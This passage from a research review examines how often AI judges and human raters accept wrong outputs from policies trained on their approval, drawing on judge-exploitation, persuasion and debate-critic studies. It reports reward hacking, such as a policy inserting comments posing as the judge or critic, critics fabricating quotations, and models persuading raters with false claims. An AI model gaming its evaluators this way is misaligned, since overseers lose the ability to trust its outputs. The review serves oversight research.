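| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 56% | 98% | over 30 times |

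Every rate at least doubled or came close to its ceiling, so a forecast that simply repeated the starting rate would have been badly wrong in all 12 cases. Three judges paired with the same policy started within two percentage points of each other and ended up accepting 76%, 86% and 89% of wrong answers. A forecaster could have foreseen that all three would accept most wrong answers, but not that one would still reject twice as many as another.

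In the idealised version of training described earlier, the odds that a judge accepts a wrong answer grow by a constant factor. In these experiments the factor ranges from about 4 to over 80, so one training run is not enough to calibrate a forecast for other judges. For example, applying the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge's factor of 17 to the 7-billion-parameter judge with the same policy would predict that it accepts 77% of wrong answers by the end of training, but it accepted 47%.

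The starting rates were better at ranking the pairings. Their rank correlation with the later rates, calculated from the table, is about 0.8, and the two pairings with the lowest starting rates also had the lowest final rates. A developer choosing between judges could therefore learn something from their starting rates. But the pairings share judges and policies, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

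Wang also looked for a better predictor of depth. On the first eight pairings, the absolute rank correlation with the final depth was 0.71 for the starting fooling rate and 0.76 for AUC. The best of eight new candidates, the calibration slope, reached 0.95. It measures how quickly the odds that an answer is right rise with the judge's score. Because he had tried several candidates on so few pairings, Wang needed a fresh test, so he fixed the predictor and its fitted line in a locked file before analysing runs with three new judges.

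The calibration slope ordered two of the three pairs of new judges correctly, and its predictions of the judges' depths were off by 0.19 on average. AUC ordered all three pairs correctly, and its predictions were off by 0.10. A random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six, so the test is inconclusive, but it gives no reason to prefer the slope. The slope mostly reflected the scale on which a judge gives scores, which varies between model families. The accuracy of the AUC predictions also varied between families. The prediction was almost exact for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge but off by 0.16 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge, which had nearly the same AUC.

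A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers can be even less informative. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge fine-tuned to check maths answers with the original model. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate (97.9% against 93.3%), yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Flaws like this barely affect accuracy until a policy produces the strings that trigger them. Wang's correlation with AUC comes from general-purpose models without such fine-tuning.

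Measurements made before training predicted errors during training much better in Chuyifei Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, the preregistered study of programming tests. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and, among those that passed the original tests, calculated the fraction that failed a stricter set. This fraction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of accepted outputs that were wrong on the same task during training. On tasks where the check had found a weakness, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

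Zhang's measurements probably carried over better because the gaps in a test suite are specific to particular tasks, while an AI judge's weaknesses can apply to every problem. The policy's habits also matter. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports runs in which the checker wrongly accepted answers whose length fell within a chosen range. The fooling rate stayed below 30% in most runs but reached about 50% in some, usually when the range was wide. Ranges near 300 tokens led to the highest rates, probably because answers settled at about that length even when the checker had no such flaw. Human raters' weaknesses are probably general too, so Wang's results should better indicate how training would change how often they are fooled.

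### More capable policies facing the same judge

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that involved no training, covers the range of capability gaps that Wang's experiment lacks. In it, 15 language models judged one another's answers to maths, knowledge and reasoning questions. Every model served as both policy and judge, so the policy was the stronger model in about half of the pairings of different models.

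Stronger policies fooled the same judge much more often. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the incorrect maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those by Qwen3-32B. The odds of acceptance rose about tenfold, or roughly 400 points in the Elo formula. The pattern held for nearly all the judges in all three subjects. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its approval would reduce the odds of an error by only 17%.

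The stronger policies' errors might have been harder to spot only because they came from harder questions. To limit this effect, the researchers compared policies only on problems that every policy got wrong at least once. Fooling rates also had no consistent relationship with difficulty. Harder problems mainly made judges reject more correct answers, often because the judge had made a mistake in its own attempt. The researchers attribute the stronger policies' higher fooling rates to the kind of error they made. Weaker policies contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while stronger ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

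This is strong evidence against the simplest evaluator account, in which a judge is fooled equally often whatever the policy. Wang's starting rates fit the same pattern on a smaller scale. Before training, the four judges that assessed both policies accepted the stronger policy's wrong answers 6 to 11 percentage points more often than the weaker policy's. After training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge still accepted more of the stronger policy's errors, but the 3-billion-parameter one accepted fewer, and the other two accepted errors from both at about the same rate. A more capable policy may therefore start with an advantage that the effects of training against the judge can later outweigh.

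Zhou, Xu and colleagues' results are also hard to explain by the capability gap alone. If only the difference in ability mattered, a stronger judge should make up for a stronger policy. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, the average of *t* and 1 − *f* levelled off at about 0.65 (chance is 0.5) as judges improved, and on hard knowledge and reasoning questions it stayed flat. GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge also shrank as the policies became stronger. An evaluator that improves in step with the policy might therefore still do worse over time if people also give the policy harder work.

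Zhang found a similar pattern with more recent models in an exploratory part of the programming study. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro read programs without running them and scored how likely each was to be correct. All the programs had passed the original tests, but some were wrong. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model had written the programs, the judges' AUCs were 0.89 and 0.79. When either judge had written them, both judges' AUCs fell to between 0.59 and 0.64. The AUCs depended much more on which model wrote the programs than on which model judged them. Zhang warns against generalising from two models, and the two sets of programs also differed in ways other than the ability of the model that wrote them.

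In that experiment, neither model was clearly worse at judging its own errors than the other model's. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical images, did find such an effect, which neither account includes. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it was the judge's own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of its own. Using a copy of the policy as the judge removes the capability gap but adds this effect, so a fooling rate measured with unrelated judges would underestimate how often the policy fools its copy.

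### Larger policies trained against one judge

The projection concerns policies that are both more capable and trained for approval, so the most useful experiments train policies of different sizes against the same evaluator. In Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues' *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GPT-4o-mini checked medical answers against lists of criteria, while Qwen2.5 policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on its verdicts. A panel of other evaluators served as the reference. The panel gave the larger policies higher marks. But as training went on, it rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. This result favours the explanation based on the evaluator's ability over the one based on the capability gap, at least for the effect of training across a more than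 fourfold range of policy sizes.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, obtained mixed results in creative writing. They trained policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to choose the better of two stories. Stories have no right answers, so the reference was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on readers' votes on Reddit. The study therefore tracks quality as that model rated it and does not measure how often the policies fooled their judges.

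With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before giving its verdict, the largest policy peaked in quality at around step 130 and then declined. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smaller ones peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The gap account would predict this pattern if larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish that this was the cause. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict immediately, the largest policy peaked at step 450, and larger policies did better throughout.

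The two judges had the same number of parameters, so the size gap between judge and policy could not have predicted which one would hold up. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories would have predicted the wrong one, because the judges that reasoned first scored higher at every size. Even among versions of the same reasoning judge, one with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Judge size still mattered, because with the policy fixed at 4 billion parameters, training with the 14-billion-parameter judge that answered immediately produced the best stories of any judge tested. Extra ability therefore continued to help after the judge was larger than the policy.

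## How growing persuasiveness changes the projection

Evaluators accept a wrong answer either because its flaw is hard to find or because its presentation is persuasive. Today's fooling rates count both cases together. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, for example, RLHF led to programs with bugs that simple tests didn't catch and to arguments that impressed readers with invented statistics. A more capable policy will probably make errors that are harder to find, but its persuasiveness may grow at a different speed. The two changes also have different effects on what evaluators accept.

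### Hidden flaws and winning presentation

Suppose an evaluator finds the flaw in a wrong output with probability *d* and rejects the output whenever they find it. If they find no flaw, they accept the output with probability *p*, which depends partly on how convincing it is. The fooling rate is then *f* = (1−*d*)*p*. A right output has no flaw to find, so an evaluator who never raises a false alarm accepts it with probability *t* = *p*. The numbers in this table are made up.

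| Policy | Flaws found *d* | Acceptance if no flaw found *p* | Fooling rate *f* | *f*/*t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.4 | 0.8 | 48% | 0.6 |
| More persuasive | 0.4 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.6 |
| Flaws better hidden | 0.1 | 0.8 | 72% | 0.9 |
| Both | 0.1 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.9 |

Better presentation raises the fooling rate from 48% to 60%, but it raises the acceptance rates of right and wrong outputs in the same proportion, so *f*/*t* stays at 0.6. If the policy's accuracy also stays the same, so does the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. Hiding flaws better raises both the fooling rate and that share.

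Persuasion does more damage if it makes evaluators dismiss flaws they have already noticed. If the more persuasive policy also persuaded evaluators to dismiss half the flaws they found, its fooling rate would be 80% and *f*/*t* would be 0.8. A projection must therefore account for how fast persuasiveness is growing and whether it can overturn a well-founded objection.

### Model size, training and attitude change

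The largest body of evidence on how persuasiveness grows comes from politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their mind. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of people who had no such conversation.

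Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with 1.59 points more attitude change (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). Extrapolating this trend, the paper projects a gain of 3.19 points for a model trained with a hundred times the computation of the leading models of early 2025. For comparison, the most persuasive ordinary model in the study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved attitudes by 11.76 points.

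The trend is clearest among open models that the researchers had fine-tuned for conversation in the same way, which gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had trained by their own methods, the estimate was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which allows for either a decline or growth faster than the overall trend. These models differ in training as well as size, and the training differences could hide an effect of size. Grok-3, which probably used the most computation of any model in the study, moved attitudes by 9.05 points, less than GPT-4o did.

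Differences in later training had larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, though the researchers believe the two were the same size. That gain is larger than the one they project from a hundredfold increase in computation. They also trained a reward model to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to pick the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. This made two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which at least matched the older GPT-4o.

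Training a model to imitate persuasive conversations brought no significant gain in the same study, though a smaller experiment with a different base model found the reverse. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026), 835 people read short political texts. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective (by 0.30 standard deviations), but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing measurable. It is hard to predict which method will work, but both studies made a small model more persuasive without making it larger. Persuasiveness can therefore jump between two versions of the same model, which a curve plotted against model size would not show.

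More persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate. Automated fact-checking, which the researchers validated against professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. The share was about 12.5 points lower for the newer GPT-4o than for the older version. When the newer version was told to emphasise facts and evidence, the most persuasive strategy overall, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims. A Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

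*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models released in 2025 on 19,145 people. In the second of its two experiments, on the minimum wage and college fees for illegal immigrants, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of participants who took its side by 18.7 percentage points, GPT-5 by 15.6, Gemini 3 by 14.7 and Grok 4 by 11.8. These averages have standard errors of 3 to 5 points, but the order was the same on both issues. Leading models from the same few months can evidently differ a good deal in persuasiveness, so a forecaster would need to know which developer made the model that evaluators will face, as well as how capable it is.

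### Length, speed and the number of claims

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI systems with skilled people and looked for the source of the AI's advantage. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could earn bonuses for changing minds. The AI systems still moved attitudes by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (interval 3.1 to 6.1).

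Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. After the coaching, the AI's advantage over them was 4.1 points. The researchers also ran a version of the AI limited to the debaters' typical message length and writing speed, so that it averaged 55 words per message with 92 seconds between messages, instead of 294 words in under a second. With these limits, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

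The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of its empathy and how enjoyable it was fell less.

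These results make the volume of information a plausible cause of persuasion, but they don't isolate its effect, because the restriction changed length and speed together and shortening a message can remove more than claims. Hackenburg and colleagues also leave open why claims persuade. Each claim might persuade a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular reader, or people might take a long list as the sign of a strong case. The last explanation would be the most worrying for anyone who relies on raters, because a long list would then persuade even raters who check none of the claims.

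Chen and colleagues' results suggest that more information does not always persuade more. They used the instructions that had worked best in the 2025 study, which told the model to rely on facts and evidence. These instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. People changed their minds more in conversations where the model urged them to act, for instance by signing a petition, but not in those where it cited more sources and numbers. However, Chen and colleagues did not assign these strategies at random.

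### What political persuasion says about raters

None of these figures is a fooling rate, because political attitudes have no gold label. If someone moves ten points towards supporting a higher minimum wage, researchers can't count that as an error. The participants also weren't looking for errors or being paid to find any. Raters, who have that job, could be harder to persuade.

One of the 2026 results concerns errors directly. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up, and the answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Participants' sense of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. People who don't check the claims seem to get almost no warning from the text that some are false.

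The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. This suggests that moderate knowledge won't remove the advantage. The result gives little idea of how a specialist would respond, because it measures only the gap between AI and human persuaders and the participants were members of the public.

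The AI's persuasive effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in the conversations that the researchers followed up five to ten months later. This matters for elections but hardly at all for evaluation, because a developer uses a rater's verdict right away.

Results may not carry over from one kind of persuasion to another. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. The effects differed between subjects and between countries. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. Counting such techniques in a model's outputs would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring how often raters accept its errors.

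### Arguing for wrong answers

Persuasion experiments resemble evaluation more closely when the questions have known answers. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people answered ten two-option questions (trivia, illusions and forecasts) while chatting with a partner who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them. The quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

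Quiz takers working alone got 70.2% right. Their accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) argued for the wrong answer, and to 62.4% when a human did. They chose that wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, also from late 2024, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 57.8%.

In this experiment, persuasion must have changed the minds of many people who would have answered correctly on their own, even though they were paid to be right. Claude's edge over human persuaders was larger for wrong answers (10.3 percentage points) than for right ones (3.5), mostly because quiz takers already accepted 85% of the right answers that humans defended, leaving little room for improvement. Compared with human persuaders, Claude raised the odds of acceptance by a factor of about 1.5 for wrong answers and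 1.4 for right ones. Once evaluators accept nearly every right answer, further gains in persuasiveness can raise only the fooling rate.

The factor of 1.5 between a 2024 model and a motivated amateur equals about 75 Elo points. By the same conversion, one round of training on approval (RLHF) added 140 to 170 points in the experiment by Wen and colleagues, about twice as much.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) varied how persuasive an AI adviser was. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not see. A single adviser, which had the text, argued for an answer that was right half the time and supplied quotations that software checked against the story. The advisers were models from 2023, mainly GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 2.1. Human judges were right 60% of the time unaided and 78% with an adviser.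 AI judges were right 48% of the time unaided and 54% with an adviser.

Khan and colleagues made advisers more persuasive by having each one write several arguments and keeping the one that another model found most convincing. The more often an adviser won, the less accurate the AI judge became. If right and wrong answers are equally common, the judge's accuracy is ½ + (*t* − *f*)/2, where *t* and *f* are how often the adviser convinces the judge when it argues for a right answer and a wrong one. Accuracy therefore falls only if *f* rises more than *t*, as it did in their experiments. They suggest that models trained with RLHF were already good at defending correct answers and poor at defending incorrect ones, so selecting the best argument helped more with the incorrect ones. If that is the reason, the difference should shrink as models become equally good at both, though by then the fooling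 rate would already be high.

Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of human judges' mistakes and recorded the causes, which comes close to separating the two routes. Of the wrong verdicts with a single adviser, 74% involved a judge who could not get the adviser to reveal the decisive evidence, and only 14% involved a judge who went along with the adviser without any plausible evidence. The separation isn't perfect, because quoting only the passages that support a wrong answer is itself a skill of presentation. Still, missing information appears to have misled these judges far more often than charm did.

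The choice of judge also affected which advisers seemed persuasive. Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 were about 140 Elo points apart with AI judges, yet human judges did about equally well with either. Both models swayed people less than GPT-4-Turbo did. A trend in persuasiveness measured with AI judges might therefore not hold for human judges. Like people, though, AI judges can be misled by a persuasive adviser. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they became more accurate about Covid and climate claims when a single adviser argued for the correct verdict, and much less accurate when it argued confidently for the wrong one.

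### Evaluators who never learn the answer

On superhuman tasks, raters will not find out whether they were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how this affects trust. Students answered two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them with an AI adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and the students learned the right answer after each conversation.

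The last of the five conversations was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the adviser always argued against the student's answer. Students sided with the adviser 82% of the time when it was wrong and 76% of the time when it was right, a difference that could be due to chance. Students whose adviser had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still sided with it 61% of the time.

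Across all the experiments, people who received feedback followed advisers with a good record 67% of the time and those with a bad record 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the consistently wrong adviser 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the adviser's record made no difference.

Liu and colleagues found that people became warier. Over the ten questions, Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question, while its success with right answers did not fall significantly. Quiz takers became much less compliant after Claude had argued against a right answer that they kept with at least 80% confidence. They could learn this way because they sometimes knew the answer. People judging a superhuman task would not know it, so Jones and colleagues' results without feedback are the better guide.

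The next table compares evaluators who could talk with a single adviser. The GPT-3.5 figures were calculated earlier from Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, in which the model gave its own answers and was not instructed to mislead.

| Adviser and study | Accuracy alone | Right answers accepted *t* | Wrong answers accepted *f* | *t* − *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, Liu and colleagues | 70% | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
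| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Liu and colleagues | 70% | 89% | 46% | 43 points |
| GPT-3.5, Recchia and colleagues | 55% | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| GPT-4.5, Jones and colleagues, last question | 51% | 76% | 82% | −6 points |

Replacing a human persuader with Claude lowered quiz takers' *t* − *f* by 7 points. The differences between studies are much larger, and *t* − *f* tends to be higher where people could answer well alone. GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three models, yet it fooled people more often than Claude did because they knew so little about law, surgery or Lojban. This pattern is only suggestive, because the studies differ in many other ways and Jones and colleagues deliberately chose questions that people found uncertain. Khan and colleagues' human judges don't fit it. They were right only 60% of the time alone but 78% of the time with an adviser, which implies a *t* − *f* of 56 points.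 They probably did this well because they could rely on the verified quotations.

### Projecting the trend, and limiting length and speed

Persuasiveness seems to grow too slowly with model size to dominate a projection. If fooling rates rose by as many points as political attitudes shifted, a hundredfold increase in computation would add about 3 points. People may be easier to persuade on reasoning questions than on politics. Jones and colleagues measured an average shift in confidence of 33 points, compared with the roughly 10 points they consider typical of comparable studies. Tripling the projected gain to account for this would make it about 10 points, still well below the 18 to 24 points that RLHF added in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. This conversion is crude, and no experiment has tested it. It also doesn't account for future training methods, which could raise persuasiveness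 much faster than size does.

Projections of the fooling rate should treat persuasiveness mainly as a result of training. Training a policy on raters' approval also trains it to persuade them, so the rise in the fooling rate measured after such training includes the effect of better presentation. Adding a separate allowance for persuasiveness would count that effect twice. An allowance makes more sense when the measured rate comes from a policy without such training.

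Limiting the length and speed of policies' outputs might protect raters only partly. In the 2026 study, such limits brought an AI down to the level of expert debaters, but it still moved attitudes by nearly 10 points, about 70% of its unrestricted effect. Speed also matters less in rating work, where the output is usually complete before the rater starts to read. The nearest equivalent is how much time a rater has for each claim, which a developer can increase by allowing more time or shortening the output.

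A shorter output makes a lone false claim easier to catch, but length hardly matters if false claims are common throughout. If a whole answer rests on one false claim and a rater has time to check six claims chosen at random, the rater will find the false one 50% of the time among 12 claims but only 16% of the time among 37. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 16.0% of claims were inaccurate on average, but 29.7% were in the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. If errors are independent, a rater who checked six claims would find at least one inaccurate claim 65% of the time at the average rate and 88% of the time at the higher rate. The loss of accuracy that accompanied persuasion in politics could therefore make a model easier to catch for raters who check its claims. It would not help with claims that raters cannot check, or with an argument whose facts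 are all true but whose reasoning is wrong.

Another limitation of this approach is that a policy trained under a word limit can learn to use its words better. The advisers in Khan and colleagues' study had at most 300 words per argument, and selecting for persuasiveness still made the AI judge less accurate. Word limits probably help AI judges more than people, since the AI judges in that study favoured longer arguments even when they were weaker. But a proof or a large program needs a certain length to be correct, and cutting it would remove steps that evaluators need to see. Evaluators might then reject more right outputs or have to take more on trust. A direct test would give paid raters the same wrong answers at several lengths, along with right answers cut in the same way, and measure *f* and *t* at each length.

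## How AI assistance for evaluators changes the fooling rate

Most studies that measured fooling rates gave evaluators no help beyond the policy's own explanations. One objection to projecting from these studies is that future evaluators will have AI critics, models that look for flaws in an output and describe them to the evaluator. A critic built from the same model as the policy will improve whenever the policy does. The gap in ability between the policy and the aided evaluator might then never widen, so the fooling rate for unaided evaluators would be the wrong starting point.

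*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI agents to argue against each other in short statements while a human judges which gave the most true and useful information. OpenAI hoped this would produce good behaviour far beyond the judge's own abilities. Two debaters who disagree could narrow their dispute to simpler and simpler facts until they reached one the judge could check.

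Early tests of debate gave uneven results. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that debate helped most when debaters could quote a text that judges could not see, and helped less when judges could read the text themselves. It also cites a 2022 finding that larger models are better critics but write outputs that are harder to critique. AI help can keep pace with the policy only if the improvement in critiquing is at least as large as the added difficulty.

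### Training a critic alongside the policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested the objection under optimisation pressure. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.) The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged throughout. The researchers used competition-style maths problems and hid the right answers from the judge and the training algorithm. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon overtook it.

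In the basic version, the policy wrote a solution and the judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The policy's reward was the share of votes that said it was. In the other version, the policy also learned to write critiques, which the judge read before voting. Its reward as critic was one minus its reward as solver. Because one model played both roles, any ability the policy gained was also available to the critic.

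Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from an early peak and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The policy learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the policy did not develop these tricks, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy remained near its peak.

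| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Hidden right answers | 77.3% |

Training on the right answers gives an approximate upper limit, 4.7 points above the judge alone. The critic added 2.1 points, about 45% of that gap. Kenton and colleagues call this percentage the share of the performance gap recovered. The upper limit comes from a single training run. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the share would have been 37% or 57%, respectively. Kenton and colleagues consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak, because a developer without the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

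They measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. In the notation used earlier, with *q* as the share of all solutions that the judge accepts,

MCC = (*t* − *f*) √(*a*(1−*a*) / (*q*(1−*q*))).

The fooling rate can change even when the MCC stays the same. If 70% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts 95% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones has the same MCC, 0.53, as a judge that accepts 77% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. The experiment therefore shows that the judge's verdicts stayed informative for longer, but not how often the policy fooled it.

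Two features of the design limit how well the result applies to superhuman tasks. Training with a critic used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, so slower learning may account for part of the delay in exploitation. The capability gap was also small, with the policy solving about 75% of the problems at its peak and the judge solving 67%.

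In a further experiment, the researchers widened the gap between policy and judge by turning off the judge's reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. Without a critic, the policy exploited this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the decline in reliability, and a further round in which the policy answered the critique slowed it more, though that round had not helped with the ordinary judge. With both the critic and the extra round, the policy was nearly as accurate as it had been with the ordinary judge and a critic. AI help can therefore make up for some of the ability that an evaluator lacks, at least in maths.

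### Critics that exploit the judge

These gains depended on limiting the length of critiques. In preliminary runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues penalised critiques above a set length and found that limits of up to 150 words kept the contest balanced. They expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

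Instructing the critic to be honest made no difference. The standard prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but its reward rose only when the judge voted against the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. With the weakened judge, critics invented quotations from the solutions they were attacking.

A critic of this kind can lower the fooling rate and still make the evaluator worse, because the evaluator may also reject more correct outputs. Studies of aided evaluators therefore need to report both *t* and *f*.

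Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment with a similar result. A Qwen3 policy became more accurate at maths, but its critic learned to raise spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. They point out that this policy could already solve most of its problems before training and had a tight limit on its reasoning. Since their own critics also came to dominate when they could write at length, the two experiments probably differ only in degree.

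### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge, using five pairs of models, each with a stronger policy and a weaker judge. The tasks were programming problems and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The judge always received the problem, the policy's answer and the policy's defence of that answer, and in one condition it also received a critic's assessment. Nobody trained the models against the judge.

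The critic helped in three of the five pairings, lowering the fooling rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points while the judges rejected right answers about as often as before. In one of these pairings, Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, so a critic can help even when the capability gap is wide. But the reductions are smaller than the 18 to 24 points that RLHF added to the fooling rate in Wen and colleagues' experiment, though the two studies used very different tasks and evaluators.

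In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did less checking of their own when given a critique. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had done its own checking 67% to 82% of the time. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised the critique. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise, based on only five pairings, that a critic must be better than the judge at classifying answers and that the judge must treat a critique as a claim to verify.

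Where critics helped, the judge scored within three points of the critic, so it inherited the critic's mistakes along with its skill. Most of those mistakes came from flaws the critic overlooked. Projecting the fooling rate for such evaluators therefore largely means projecting how often the critic misses the policy's errors.

Researchers disagree about whether the critic needs training too. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, which a weaker model then scored. Picking the solutions this judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems. Adding a critic prevented this drop, and also picking the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference. A rebuttal round raised accuracy on programming problems and puzzles but lowered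 it on formal proofs. The study used only 28 questions, so it could have missed small effects.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where using a critic that did not learn alongside the policy was no better than having no critic, or was worse. The results probably differ because Arcadia Alignment chose among solutions the model had already written. During a long training run, a policy can learn what a fixed critic tends to overlook and write new solutions that exploit it.

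### People with AI assistants

AI assistance may affect human raters and AI judges differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%, while weaker AI judges failed to correct themselves. Experiments with AI judges could therefore underestimate how much debate helps people.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports less encouraging results. People recruited online checked whether sentences written by Gemini were accurate, with various kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. The fact-checker was right about only 60.5% of these, so the comparison shows what happens when an assistant is often wrong.

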